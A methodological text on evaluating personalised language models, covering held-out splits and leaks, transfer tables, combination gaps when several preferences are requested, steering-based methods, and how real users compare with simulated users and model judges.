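### Four splits and their leaks

An evaluator can hold out prompts, users, topics or preference dimensions. Each split tests a different kind of generalisation and can go wrong in a different way.

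| Held out | What a good score shows | A typical leak |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The model learned the user's preference, not just which answers they chose | A test prompt paraphrases a training prompt |
| Users | It can fit a new person from a few choices | Two simulated users come from the same persona |
| Topics | It can carry a preference over to another subject | Tenancy law is held out, but the training data include disputes with landlords |
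| Dimensions | It can infer or learn a kind of preference it did not train on | A held-out "brevity" resembles a trained "density" |

Test results are easier to interpret when only one thing changes at a time. If a model fails with new users on a new preference dimension, the evaluator cannot tell whether the users or the dimension caused the failure. A final test with everything new is still worth adding, because a deployed assistant faces those conditions.

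Topic splits can be narrow or broad. *PRISM-X* includes a topic unseen in training, while *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026) tests transfer from one application to another. It derives a written summary of someone's preferences from their behaviour in a recommendation system and uses it to personalise dialogue for the same person.

Dimension splits are the hardest to keep free of overlap between training and test. Suppose "density" means how much information each sentence carries. Dense answers tend to be short, so a model trained on density has already learned to give some users shorter answers. If it is then tested on "brevity", it will seem to adapt quickly to a new dimension that it had partly learned in training.

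Comparing the definitions of a trained preference and a held-out one may not reveal that they overlap. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained models on 49 values one at a time, with 4,000 preference pairs for each, and measured how the training changed the models' behaviour on 66 values. The similarity of two values' written descriptions barely predicted how much training on one affected the other, with a correlation of 0.05. The similarity of the model's internal activations when it applied the two values was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.45. The study concerns values trained into a model for all users, but it is a good reason not to rely on definitions when judging whether two preferences overlap.

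When warmth is the preference left out of training, the evaluator should score every training answer for warmth and keep only pairs in which the two answers are about equally warm. Removing only the pairs labelled "warmth" is not enough, because the answers in pairs about length may also differ in warmth. The language model's original training will still have included warm and cold writing, so warmth is new only to the personalisation method. To isolate what that method contributes, the evaluator can give the same examples to the same language model without the personalisation training.

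### A transfer table

A *transfer table* shows what a model learns from examples on each dimension. The numbers in the table below are invented for illustration. Each row is the dimension that the user's example choices were about, each column is the dimension tested, and each cell is the personalisation gain in percentage points.

| Examples about | Tested on length | Tested on depth | Tested on warmth |
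|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 20 | 6 | −3 |
| Depth | 5 | 18 | 1 |
| Warmth | −2 | 0 | 15 |

The cells on the diagonal, where the model is tested on what its examples were about, average 17.7 points, while the other six average 1.2. This model learns what it is shown and infers little else, which is not visible in the average of all nine cells, 6.7.

The gain of 6 points on depth from examples about length could be sound inference. If users split evenly on both dimensions and always follow their preferences, a correlation of 0.2 between the two allows a gain of up to 10 points. If the correlation were only 0.05, the limit would be 2.5 points, and a gain of 6 would suggest a leak or stereotyped test users. The −3 on warmth means that the examples about length made the model worse at matching users' preferences for warmth.

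Detecting gains this small takes many test pairs. With 500 pairs per cell, and exactly one of the two models right on 30% of them, the margin of error is about 5 points either way. The off-diagonal gains of 5 and 6 points are then borderline, and the other four off-diagonal figures are indistinguishable from zero.

Liu and colleagues' results form a real table of this kind, though its rows are the values they trained on rather than examples from a user. Their scale runs from −1, where the model never follows a value after training, to 1, where it always does. For one 8-billion-parameter model, training on a value raised the score for that value by 0.33 on average. Scores for other values rose or fell by an average of 0.18, more than half the intended effect, and the largest loss was 0.79. If personalisation behaved in the same way, testing only the diagonal would miss large changes elsewhere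 in the table.

A transfer table needs several controls:

- The answers in each example pair should differ only on the dimension of that row. If the long answers are also technical, the first row gives the model direct evidence about depth.
- Another row should use examples that reveal none of the three preferences. Any gain there comes from seeing the task, not from knowing the user.
- Reversing the choices in the examples should reverse the predictions on the diagonal. Li and colleagues made this check on the two models they trained on AlignX. On P-SOUPS, both changed their ranking of the two answers to match the reversed preferences in about 60% of cases. On AlignX's own test, they did so in 37% and 51%. Ordinary instruction-following models managed only 3% to 15% across the two tests.
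- To test a new dimension, the evaluator has to fill in the table twice, with and without that dimension in training. If the warmth cell falls from 15 points to 9 when training leaves out warmth, the model keeps 60% of its gain on a dimension it has not trained on.

### Guessing from personality

In *PACIFIC*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could use personality to infer preferences they hadn't been shown. For example, a friend could guess that someone who dislikes small talk and finds parties tiring would rather not spend Saturday at a rooftop mixer, even if the subject had never come up. Zhao and colleagues labelled each preference with a high or low level of one of the Big Five personality traits. They then gave the models multiple-choice questions in which only one of four answers suited the user. The models saw the user's preferences from other areas of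 life, but not the preference that determined the right answer.

The first column shows results on PrefEval, an existing benchmark of invented preferences. The second shows results for Gemma-3-4B on a dataset that Zhao and colleagues wrote.

| Preferences shown | PrefEval | Their own dataset |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.25% | 25.75% |
| Five, with mixed traits | 67.5% | 29.25% |
| Five, with the same trait as the question | 82.5% | 63.0% |
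| The same-trait five plus two mismatched ones | 72.92% | 61.75% |

On PrefEval, same-trait preferences raised accuracy by 36 points and mixed preferences raised it by 21, so the shared trait accounts for the other 15. Zhao and colleagues call the 21-point gain slight, though it is more than half of the total. Perhaps any list of preferences makes a model less likely to give the most obvious answer. On the researchers' own dataset, almost all of the gain came from the shared trait.

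Neither result shows how well a model could guess a real person's preferences, because no real person held these sets of preferences. The experimenters built each "user" from separate statements with the same trait as the right answer, so they created the correlation themselves. For their own dataset, they also wrote the preferences to express the traits. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 99.25% on that dataset with same-trait preferences, but real people could be that predictable only if personality determined nearly all of their choices.

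Some human evidence suggests that the link between traits and preferred answers is more than a stereotype. Fifteen annotators answered questions matched to their strongest trait, and 91% of the time they preferred the answer the dataset assigned to people with that trait. But people with the opposite trait did not answer the same questions, so the 91% may partly reflect answers that most people would like.

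The same-trait condition also depends on labels that a working assistant would not have. When an ordinary search model had to find relevant preferences without labels, accuracy on the second dataset was 30.25%, compared with 25% for guessing. Training the search model to match traits raised accuracy to 43%, which is a more realistic figure for inference here than 63%.

When Gemma was asked to name a trait from someone's stated preferences, it identified every high level correctly but only 0% to 40% of the low ones. Zhao and colleagues suspect that its training makes it less likely to describe people in ways that sound unflattering, such as low in openness. A user who likes routine might then get recommendations suited to someone more adventurous, so evaluators should report inference accuracy separately for high and low levels of each trait.

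### Learning two new dimensions

Li and colleagues, who built AlignX and its 90-dimension preference space, tested how models adapt to two dimensions outside that space, humour (witty or serious) and pragmatism (practical or theoretical). They trained three models on 6,355 examples of the new preferences and tested them on 1,000 more. Two of the models had already been trained on AlignX, and the third was plain Llama-3.1-8B.

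| Starting model | Accuracy on the new dimensions |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.82% |
| AlignX model that reads the persona directly | 53.55% |
| AlignX model that first infers a preference profile | 53.73% |

The paper's 1.91-point advantage is the gap between the first row and the last. Li and colleagues find it statistically significant and conclude that training on many dimensions teaches a general ability to align with preferences. Llama is a fair baseline, since it had the same training on the new dimensions. But the advantage amounts to about 19 test items in 1,000, and guessing would score 50%. All three models learned very little about humour or pragmatism, and earlier training on AlignX helped two of them slightly.

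The experiment also does not show that the models can adapt from a handful of choices, which is what a user would notice. The models first trained on thousands of examples of the new dimensions. A stricter test would leave humour out of training entirely and show the model only a few of the user's own choices between witty and serious answers.

To show that the two dimensions were new, Li and colleagues report that neither had a correlation above 0.0985 with any of the original 90. This rules out a near-duplicate, but a new dimension could still overlap with several of the originals combined. If the 90 were uncorrelated with one another and each had a correlation of 0.0985 with humour, together they would explain 87% of its variation. The true figure is probably much lower, and the evaluator could find it by predicting humour from all 90.

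Another AlignX experiment shows that a model can improve on a test resembling its training data while getting worse on other data. Increasing the training data from about 92,000 examples to 1.3 million raised the accuracy of the model that reads the persona directly from 70.9% to 75.2% on AlignX's own test, but lowered it from 76.5% to 63.3% on P-SOUPS, which was not part of its training. The model that first infers a profile improved on both, from 64.8% to 71.1% on AlignX and from 76.6% to 81.7% on P-SOUPS. An evaluator using only the AlignX test would have preferred the first model and missed its drop on P-SOUPS.

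### From simulated users to real ones

Few-shot preference optimisation (*FSPO*; Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model on simulated users, with the aim of personalising it to real ones. In each training step, the model receives a few of one user's choices and is trained to predict another. Over many users, it learns how to learn a user's preferences from a few choices, which is called *meta-learning*. In an optional extra step, the model writes a description of the user before it answers.

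The largest test used 1,500 personas that varied in age, gender and location. With new users and new questions, FSPO's answers beat those of the original model, Llama 3.2 3B, in 82.6% of comparisons. With the written description, they won 90.3%, nearly as many as when the model received the user's true description (90.9%). A model trained with the same objective but without FSPO's method won 72.4%, so much of the improvement over the original model seems to come from preference training in general.

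Simulated users of this kind are also easier to learn from than people. When a persona did not determine a choice, Singh and colleagues had a language model pick an answer at random and add a detail to the persona to justify it. This reduced the uncertainty in the users' choices from 0.64 to 0.13, on a scale where a coin toss scores 0.69. The researchers also regenerated data when users disagreed with one another too much.

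The FSPO model nevertheless did well with real people. Fifty participants first chose between pairs of answers, which gave the model examples of their preferences, and then judged answers to 11 new questions. They preferred FSPO's answers to the original model's 68.2% of the time, and to those of a model fine-tuned on varied viewpoints 72.3% of the time. This is good evidence of transfer to new people and new prompts, but weaker evidence of personalisation, because neither comparison model was trained on the same preferences pooled across users. Showing each participant some answers written for somebody else would have helped to show whether personalisation made the difference.

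The study does not test transfer to new dimensions. The participants may well have had preferences that no simulated user had, but Singh and colleagues did not analyse those separately.

*P-GenRM* also reports a test on new users, with questions from LaMP-QA and only three past interactions per person. Six language models answered the questions, and three models scored the answers against each user's rubric. The scores were used to rank the six models in each of three subject areas, and each reward model's own rankings were compared with these. P-GenRM had an average rank correlation of 0.638, compared with 0.619 for the best alternative, the much larger Qwen3-235B.

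That is the smallest lead the test could have produced, because with six models and no ties, a rank correlation can only change in steps of 0.057, and one step in one of three subject areas changes the average by 0.019. Two of the three scoring models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the six models scored.

A more basic weakness of the measure is that a reward model can rank six language models correctly by identifying which writes the best answers overall, without any information about the individual users. The result shows that P-GenRM still works reasonably well on a new dataset, but not that it learned each new person's preferences from three interactions.

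### Preferences applied where they do not belong

A model can also apply a preference where it doesn't fit. For example, someone who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for audio to help them sleep, and the assistant recommends fast dance tracks. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) introduces RPEval, a benchmark that tests for this kind of mistake. For each request and remembered preference, the model has to decide whether to ignore the preference, offer suggestions based on it alongside general ones, or let it determine the whole answer. The table shows how often people and models made the right decision in each of these three cases.

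| | Ignore it | Use it alongside general suggestions | Let it determine the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% |

Three of the four models ignored irrelevant preferences less often than the 33% expected from random guessing, even though they were prompted to judge whether each preference applied. Results were worse with several irrelevant preferences at once. When given three to eight, people correctly rejected all of them in 75% of cases, while GPT-5 never did and the other models did in 5% to 12% of cases.

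Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. Four models are too few to establish that, and the smallest, Qwen2.5-7B, scored lowest when there was only one preference to ignore. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper, counts irrelevance as one of four kinds of over-personalisation, along with repetition, inappropriate remarks and sycophancy. Adding a memory system had different and sometimes opposite effects on over-personalisation, depending on the model, which also complicates Feng and colleagues' conclusion.

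*OP-Bench* (2026) reports that memory systems retrieve a substantial number of stored entries that are irrelevant to the request, and that the model then pays too much attention to the retrieved entries. An evaluator can tell whether retrieval or generation is at fault by removing the irrelevant entries by hand and rerunning the test.

Feng and colleagues address this by using the wording of a request as evidence of what the user meant. For each possible meaning, their system predicts how the user would have phrased the request and compares that with what they wrote. For example, someone who wanted rhythmic music to fall asleep to would probably have mentioned the rhythm. When several preferences were present, the model treated all of them correctly in 24% of cases with this method, compared with 6.7% with the best of the simpler prompts.

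Every test split, and especially the one for new topics, should include requests to which the preference doesn't apply. If Chloe wants encouragement on every topic in the test, a model that always encourages her gets full marks. The test should therefore also include questions for which she would prefer a plain answer, such as how many litres there are in a gallon. The evaluator has to report the two groups separately, because a model that always encourages her might score 100% where the preference applies and 0% where it doesn't.

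## Testing several preferences at once

A model may give Asha terse answers when she asks only for brevity and technical answers when she asks only for depth, yet fail when she asks for both. The two preferences may conflict, because an explanation of a heat pump's thermodynamics may not fit into three sentences. They may also depend on the same surface feature. For example, a model that makes answers more technical by making them longer loses depth when it has to be brief. Or the preferences may interfere inside the model, such as when steering for one alters the activations that express the other.

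### The combination gap

Suppose a model is tested on one preference at a time and gets the length right in 85% of answers, the depth right in 80% and the warmth right in 75%. If these successes were independent, the model would meet all three preferences together in 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 51% of answers. If it meets all three in only 38%, the *combination gap* is 13 percentage points. The margin of error on the gap is about 6 points either way with 500 answers for each of the four measurements, and about 13 points with 100 answers for each.

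Even with a gap of zero, the model would still miss at least one of the three preferences about half the time, so the evaluator should report the joint success rate alongside the gap.

To find the cause of the gap, the evaluator can measure how often the answers to the combined request satisfy each preference. Suppose the three success rates are 75%, 72% and 68%. Their product is 37%, close to the observed 38%, so the gap arises because the model fails to satisfy each preference more often when all three are requested together than when each is requested alone.

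Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, found this pattern with instructions that a program can check, such as including a keyword. They gave models up to ten compatible instructions at once and estimated how often the models would follow all of them. Estimates made by multiplying the success rates for each instruction given alone were off by an average of 21 points for five instructions and 34 for ten. Estimates made by multiplying the rates measured with the other instructions present were off by only 4 and 2 points.

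A single instruction can account for much of the loss. In Harada and colleagues' coding test, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a maximum line length 99% of the time when that was the only style rule and 20% of the time when five others were added. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 97% to 2%. A developer who saw only the joint rate would not have known that line length was the problem. These are 2024 models, and the reasoning models in the study did better, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems.

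### When independence is the wrong yardstick

Some prompts are easier than others, so successes on different preferences occur together. Suppose a model meets each of three preferences 100% of the time on half the prompts and 60% of the time on the other half. Its success rate on each preference is 80%, and the product of the three rates is 51%. But if the preferences did not interfere with each other, the model would meet all three in (100% + 22%) / 2 = 61% of answers. An evaluator who observed 51% and compared it with the product would report no gap, although the model had lost 10 points to interference. A safer method is to sample several answers to each prompt, multiply the success rates within each prompt, and then average the products over prompts.

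A model that satisfies one preference is also more likely to satisfy another that shares a feature with it. If simple answers are nearly always short, a model that satisfies a preference for simplicity will usually satisfy one for brevity too. The rate at which it satisfies both can then exceed the product of the two separate rates, even if the model has no skill at combining preferences.

Conflict between instructions has the opposite effect. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) calls a conflict *hard* when no answer can follow both instructions, and *soft* when following both is possible but difficult, as with writing at least 300 words without repeating any. Under a hard conflict, the product predicts successes that no model could achieve.

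Elder and colleagues also propose a conflict score for a set of instructions. A model answers the same question with each pair of instructions, and the score is the number of answers that break at least one of their two instructions, divided by the number of instructions in the set. The average score rose from 0.24 for two instructions to 2.03 for ten, and sets with higher scores had lower success rates. They conclude that conflict partly explains why models follow long lists of instructions less reliably.

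The rise itself is weak evidence for that. The number of pairs grows faster than the number of instructions, so the score would have risen from 0.24 to 2.16 even if every pair were equally difficult. The count also includes pairs in which one instruction is hard to follow on its own. To isolate conflict, an evaluator should compare the success rate for following both instructions in a pair with the product of the success rates for following each one alone.

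### Building the test

**Held-out combinations.** The model should see every level of every dimension in training, but only some of the combinations. With the three heat-pump dimensions, an evaluator could train on the nine balanced profiles given earlier (ignoring structure) and test on the other 18. The model would then have seen every pair of levels, and only the combinations of three would be new. A harder test would train on just three profiles, enough to show each level once. But each length would then always come with the same depth and warmth, as short always came with simple in Dan's case, so failure might be unavoidable.

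The drop in accuracy on new combinations depends heavily on how the combinations are split between training and testing. *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares three splits, using attributes such as sentiment, tense and topic. For one method, Contrastive Prefix, accuracy was 3 points lower on new combinations than on familiar ones when training left out a single combination, 11 points lower when it left out half of them, chosen to differ as much as possible from the rest, and 22 points lower when it included as few combinations as possible. These figures are averages over the attributes, so the rate of getting every attribute right at once may have fallen further.

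The evaluator should test one preference, then two, then three, on the same prompts. Extrapolating more than one or two preferences beyond those tested is risky. When Harada and colleagues fitted a curve to results for up to five instructions, its predictions for ten were off by 15 points on average. The average error fell to 3 points when they used results for up to nine.

Tests should vary the order in which preferences are stated, because a model may favour whichever comes first or last. Three preferences can be stated in six orders, and the results should include the average score across orders and the largest difference between any two. Stating preferences over several turns is a separate condition, because it gives the model a chance to revise. In *SWE-IF* (2025), a test of coding instructions, models followed instructions better when given them over several turns than when given them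 all at once.

The quality of the text should be scored separately from instruction-following, because a model can follow every instruction and still not answer the question. Elder and colleagues found that when one model was given eight instructions, 4% of its answers were unrelated to the question. A program should check whatever instructions it can, such as the number of words, because a language model can misjudge whether they were followed. In Harada and colleagues' test with ten instructions, GPT-4o judged that 66% of answers followed all of them, when the true figure was 21%.

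### CLIPer: a classifier that guides each word

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CLIPer*, combine preferences while the model writes, without changing its parameters. They use the six preferences from P-SOUPS, such as concise, playful and suitable for a primary-school pupil. At each step, the language model gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A much smaller classifier estimates how well the text would fit each preference if it continued with that token. The method then multiplies the two:

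p(token | text, preferences) ∝ p(token | text) × p(c₁ | text, token)^α₁ × p(c₂ | text, token)^α₂ × …

Here c₁ and c₂ are the user's preferences, and each α sets how strongly its preference affects the text. Suppose the model's next word would be "refrigerant" with probability 0.6 or "fluid" with probability 0.4, and the classifier gives these words probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3 of fitting Ben's wish for plain language. With α = 1, the products are 0.06 and 0.12. Dividing each by their sum raises the chance of "fluid" from 40% to 67%.

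Multiplying the classifier's probabilities assumes that the preferences are independent given the text. With this assumption, Su and colleagues did not have to train on combinations of preferences. To check it, they generated texts for each preference and used a reward model to score them on all six preferences. Scores for opposites such as concise and verbose had strong negative correlations, but the method never combines opposites. Most other correlations were low.

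That check does not address a problem in the classifier. Its six probabilities must add up to 1, so it treats the preferences as alternatives, and a text that is both concise and playful cannot score above 0.5 on both. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, Fudge, an earlier method that also guides a model with classifiers, had 59% accuracy on familiar combinations but only 42% on new ones.

The table shows how often CLIPer beat each alternative, averaged over two sets of questions. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and the reward model that had selected the classifier's training examples.

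| Preferences | Judge | Against prompting | Against the untailored model | Against fine-tuned or merged models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Reward model | 54% | 83% | 75% |
| One | GPT-4o-mini | 52% | 84% | 41% |
| Two | Reward model | 51% | 75% | 68% |
| Two | GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 70% | 47% |
| Three | Reward model | 53% | 85% | 80% |
| Three | GPT-4o-mini | 54% | 81% | 57% |

The last column depends heavily on the judge. With one preference, CLIPer won 75% of comparisons when judged by the reward model it had learned from, but only 41% when judged by GPT-4o-mini.

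CLIPer's win rate under GPT-4o-mini rose from 41% with one preference to 47% with two and 57% with three, and Su and colleagues conclude that CLIPer handles additional preferences better than P-SOUPS does. However, the comparison with one preference was against a model fine-tuned for that preference, while the other two were against P-SOUPS mergers of such models. Only the 10-point rise from two preferences to three compares CLIPer with the same method, and it is some evidence that merging works less well as the number of models grows. CLIPer's win rate against prompting stayed between 50% and 54% throughout, which is no sign that it gains from extra preferences.

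Six doctoral students also compared CLIPer with prompting on 50 questions, for a user who wanted simple, playful and concise answers. They preferred CLIPer 65% of the time, but two students raised that figure by choosing it 86% and 90% of the time. The other four averaged 54%.

The GPT-4o-mini judge was instructed to ignore whether answers were correct or helpful. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asked for the layers of the TCP/IP model of computer networks, with a protocol for each. CLIPer's answer for a primary-school pupil listed the seven layers of a different model, compared them to parts of a cake and named no protocols. A judge following those instructions could still have picked that answer.

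### How a win rate can rise while success falls

A win rate compares two systems, so it can rise while both get worse. Suppose an answer wins if it meets all the user's preferences and its rival does not, and ties count as half a win. The win rate is then 50% plus half the difference between the two systems' joint success rates, meaning the share of each system's answers that meet all the preferences. The numbers below are invented.

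| Preferences | Model meets all | Rival meets all | Win rate, ties as half | Win rate, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Two | 50% | 40% | 55% | 60% |
| Three | 30% | 15% | 58% | 71% |

With each added preference, the model looks better but satisfies all of a user's preferences less often. The last column, which assumes that the two systems succeed independently, shows that dropping ties exaggerates the apparent improvement. Su and colleagues report no joint success rates for CLIPer, so it is unclear whether its results hide a similar decline.

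An evaluator should report the joint success rate first, because it describes what a user receives and does not change when somebody picks a weaker baseline. A win rate is also useful, especially for qualities such as warmth that have no obvious pass mark, as long as the baseline stays the same at every step.

### Steering tokens: learning to combine

Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, report how often a response shows all the requested behaviours at once. They used 15 behaviours that a program can check, covering language, length, letter case and number of sentences. For each behaviour, they trained a *steering token*, an artificial word that has the same effect on the model as a written instruction such as "Answer in French". They did not change the model's own parameters.

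They then trained one more token to mean "and". It goes between two steering tokens, and its training rewards the model for answering as it would if both instructions were written out. This stage used pairs drawn from 11 of the behaviours. The other four (German, title case, 70–90 words and three sentences) had steering tokens but never appeared with "and" in training. An unseen combination contains at least one of these four. All combinations of three were new, because training used only pairs.

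The table shows how often Qwen3-8B met every requirement, averaged over all orders. The last column is the average difference between the best and worst order for three behaviours, in percentage points.

| Method | Two, seen | Two, unseen | Three, seen behaviours | Three, unseen | Effect of order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 90.7% | 71.8% | 83.7% | 54.0% | 18.1 |
| Steering tokens, no "and" | 81.3% | 62.1% | 59.6% | 33.2% | 55.8 |
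| With the ordinary word "and" | 82.9% | 66.4% | 68.8% | 47.1% | 40.7 |
| With the trained "and" | 90.9% | 76.9% | 83.1% | 59.5% | 25.5 |
| Trained "and" plus instructions | 92.2% | 76.3% | 87.9% | 62.9% | 15.2 |

The trained "and" raised success on unseen combinations of three from 33.2% to 59.5% (59.6% in the paper's text), compared with 47.1% for the ordinary word. Adding written instructions raised it further to 62.9%. Much of the difference between seen and unseen combinations is due to harder behaviours in the unseen ones, since written instructions alone also fell from 83.7% to 54.0% despite needing no training on combinations. Radevski and colleagues note that title case conflicts with German capitalisation rules.

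The single-behaviour results allow a rough estimate of the combination gap. Steering tokens worked 94.7% of the time for the 11 familiar behaviours and 83.2% for the four held-out ones. Multiplying these rates gives 85% for three familiar behaviours, 2 points above the observed 83.1%. For unseen combinations, it gives about 75% with one held-out behaviour and 66% with two, and nearly all of them are of these two kinds. The observed average was 59.5%, so the gap is between 6 and 15 points. Without "and", it would be between 32 and 41.

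The results for Qwen3-8B are close to the method's best. On unseen combinations of three behaviours, the trained "and" beat written instructions in only four of the seven models, while using both beat instructions alone in all seven. With Qwen3-14B, adding a fourth behaviour, answering in a structured data format called JSON, lowered success from 76.3% to 53.5% for steering tokens but only from 70.6% to 64.4% for instructions. Steering tokens were therefore the better method for three behaviours but the worse one for four, which a test of only three would have missed.

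A model judge also rated the text, and gave answers written with the trained "and" 4.9 out of 5. It rated only answers that met every requirement, so the score does not cover the rest. All of these behaviours have a clear pass-or-fail test, so the results may not carry over to combinations without one, such as warm and technical.

### Adding steering vectors

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested the aspects of style that such checks leave out. They added steering vectors to a model's internal activations, computing each vector as the average difference between activations when the model writes with a trait and when it writes without it.

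They took their traits from the PLUME benchmark. Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) built it in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* to test whether a model can infer a person's preferences from their writing. Its tasks are to summarise a text or write an email from notes, and each artificial user has four preferences, such as using emojis or writing long, flowing sentences. A model judge rates each preference from −2 (the text clearly contradicts it) to +2 (the text clearly shows it), and the score is the average of these ratings.

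The average score can hide a failure on one preference. Three preferences rated +2 and one rated −2 average 1, the same as four preferences rated +1. An evaluator using PLUME to test combinations of preferences should also report how often every preference scores at least +1.

Subbiah and colleagues specified preferences directly, applying steering vectors for 36 traits to two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Even when applied one at a time, the vectors worked unevenly. Formal tone and step-by-step structure were among the easiest traits to produce in both models, while rhyme and screenplay style were among the hardest. Many traits were also less clear in emails and summaries than in answers to short questions like those used to make the vectors, though tweet style was clearer. Different judges scored the two settings on different scales, so the scoring may explain some of the difference.

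They then applied two vectors at once and compared several ways of combining them. Expression and coherence are both scored from 0 to 100, and the researchers regard coherence below 75 as a sign of trouble.

| Way of combining two vectors | Qwen: expression lost | Qwen: coherence | Llama: expression lost | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove their overlap and add them | 28.5 | 36.8 | 15.7 | 56.0 |
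| Apply them at different layers | 26.6 | 40.5 | 18.9 | 47.7 |
| Average them at their tuned strengths | 29.9 | 47.9 | 19.9 | 65.0 |
| Average them at equal length, layer 16 | 40.1 | 97.0 | 25.7 | 94.5 |
| Average them at equal length, layer 20 | 20.1 | 75.9 | 22.7 | 87.6 |

For every method, trait expression was at least 15 points lower than with a single vector, and one trait often dominated the other. On PLUME's tasks, expression kept falling as vectors were added, and with four vectors most methods produced little or no sign of the traits.

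Part of this decline comes from dilution, as with merged models. Averaging four vectors at a fixed total strength gives each one only a quarter of the strength it would have alone. That would also explain why the text became more coherent as Subbiah and colleagues averaged more vectors. They suggest raising the strength with the number of traits, but the methods in the table that kept more of each vector's strength mostly produced less coherent text.

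Bo, Xu and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result in *Steerable Chatbots*, where they steered restaurant and travel suggestions by cuisine and age group at once. The two effects roughly added up, with some loss at high steering strengths. But they had chosen the two of five preferences that overlapped least, so the result is closer to a best case than a typical one.

### When a user's own preferences conflict

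Most of these tests avoid conflicting preferences. PLUME tries not to give one user contradictory preferences such as emojis and a formal tone, Harada and colleagues used only compatible instructions, and CLIPer never combines opposites. But real users do have conflicting preferences, and a pass mark that requires a response to satisfy all of them at once is no use in those cases.

Suppose Asha asks a question whose technical answer cannot fit into three sentences. No answer can meet all her preferences, so the question lowers every model's joint success rate without showing which answer she would prefer. Her weights show that she would prefer a short, plain answer to a long, technical one. Three plain sentences in a neutral tone meet her preferences for length (0.5) and warmth (0.1), for a total of 0.6. A neutral, technical page meets those for depth (0.4) and warmth, for a total of 0.5.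 The best attainable score is 0.6, so the short answer gets 100% of what was possible and the long one 83%.

This rule gives six technical sentences the same 0.5 as the full page, although Asha might like them better than either alternative. Only her choices can show how much credit a compromise deserves, so the evaluator should include compromises among the answers she compares. If she sometimes picks the brief answer and sometimes the detailed one, repeating the same pairs can help show whether she is indifferent or her preference depends on the question. If she is indifferent, the test should accept either answer.

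A lasting preference can also conflict with a passing wish. Bo and colleagues describe a user on a low income who asks for a restaurant and adds, "I want to treat myself!" A chatbot that responds only to the request might suggest a Michelin-starred restaurant she cannot afford. They propose steering the chatbot towards budget options in the background, so that it answers her request with a restaurant at the upper end of her price range.

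If a user likes both low prices and luxury, a score for cheapness would favour the cheapest restaurant in town, and a score for luxury would favour a Michelin-starred one. Rather than rely on these separate scores, the evaluator should ask the user to choose among an everyday restaurant, a special but affordable one and an extravagant one, and record the choice before testing any model. The report should give results for conflicting preferences in a separate row, because a model can combine compatible preferences well and still prioritise the wrong one when two conflict.

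## Who judges the answers: real users, simulated users and models

Only Asha knows whether an answer suited her, but asking her takes time and money, so most researchers use a substitute. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) looked at 31 papers on personalisation from ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing. Eighteen used synthetic users and 17 used model judges, while only two reported studies with real end users. Whether a substitute is good enough depends on what it has to judge, because judging whether an answer fits Asha's written profile is much easier than predicting whether she will like it.

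### Asking the same people two years later

In 2025, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated answers for PRISM two years earlier. In this new experiment, PRISM-X, each person compared four models without knowing which was which:

- The base model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with no further training.
- The pooled model was the same model after direct preference optimisation on everyone's PRISM ratings.
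- The personalised model learned from the same ratings with P-DPO, so it had an embedding fitted to the participant's own earlier ratings.
- The prompted model had a description of the participant in its prompt. Some participants got an 8-billion-parameter version and others a 70-billion one.

Each participant talked to the models about four subjects: anything they liked, their values, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing. For each subject, they wrote one opening prompt and picked the best of the four models' answers. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, and rated them from 0 to 100.

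| Model | First choice among opening answers | Rating compared with base | Length of first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.78 | about 355 characters |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 | about 355 characters |
| Base | 22.0% | 0 | 306 characters |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 | 262 characters |

The personalised model came first, but only 1.46 points ahead of the pooled one. The difference was statistically significant in the ratings but not in the final rankings. The results imply that participants choosing between the two models' opening answers would pick the personalised one about 53% of the time. In P-DPO's original test on PRISM, with GPT-4 as judge and a generous rule for ties, the figure was 62% to 66%. The two tests also used different prompts, but the gap is a reason to be careful with model judges.

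The personalised model gained 5.78 points over the base model, but three quarters of that gain also appeared in the pooled model, which had no information about the individual. A gain over an untuned model therefore combines the effects of preference training and personalisation. The human studies of FSPO and PReF did not include a pooled model, so the gains they report may also come partly from preference training.

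The small margin may understate what personalisation can do. Kirk and colleagues point out that the pooled model also learned from these participants' ratings. That model may already have suited them on any subjects they had also discussed two years earlier. Changing tastes are a less likely explanation for the small margin, since 92% of participants agreed that their old statement of what they wanted from an AI still applied. The poor result for prompting may not apply to current assistants, because the researchers used fairly small open models and did not optimise the prompts.

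The two trained models kept their advantage over the base model on emotional wellbeing, a topic that was not among PRISM's subjects. This is good evidence that preference training carries over to a new topic, but weak evidence that personalisation does. The margin of error on a difference between two models was about 1.3 points either way with all four subjects together. With one subject it would be about 2.6 points, which is too wide to detect a difference of 1.46.

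### What the participants rewarded

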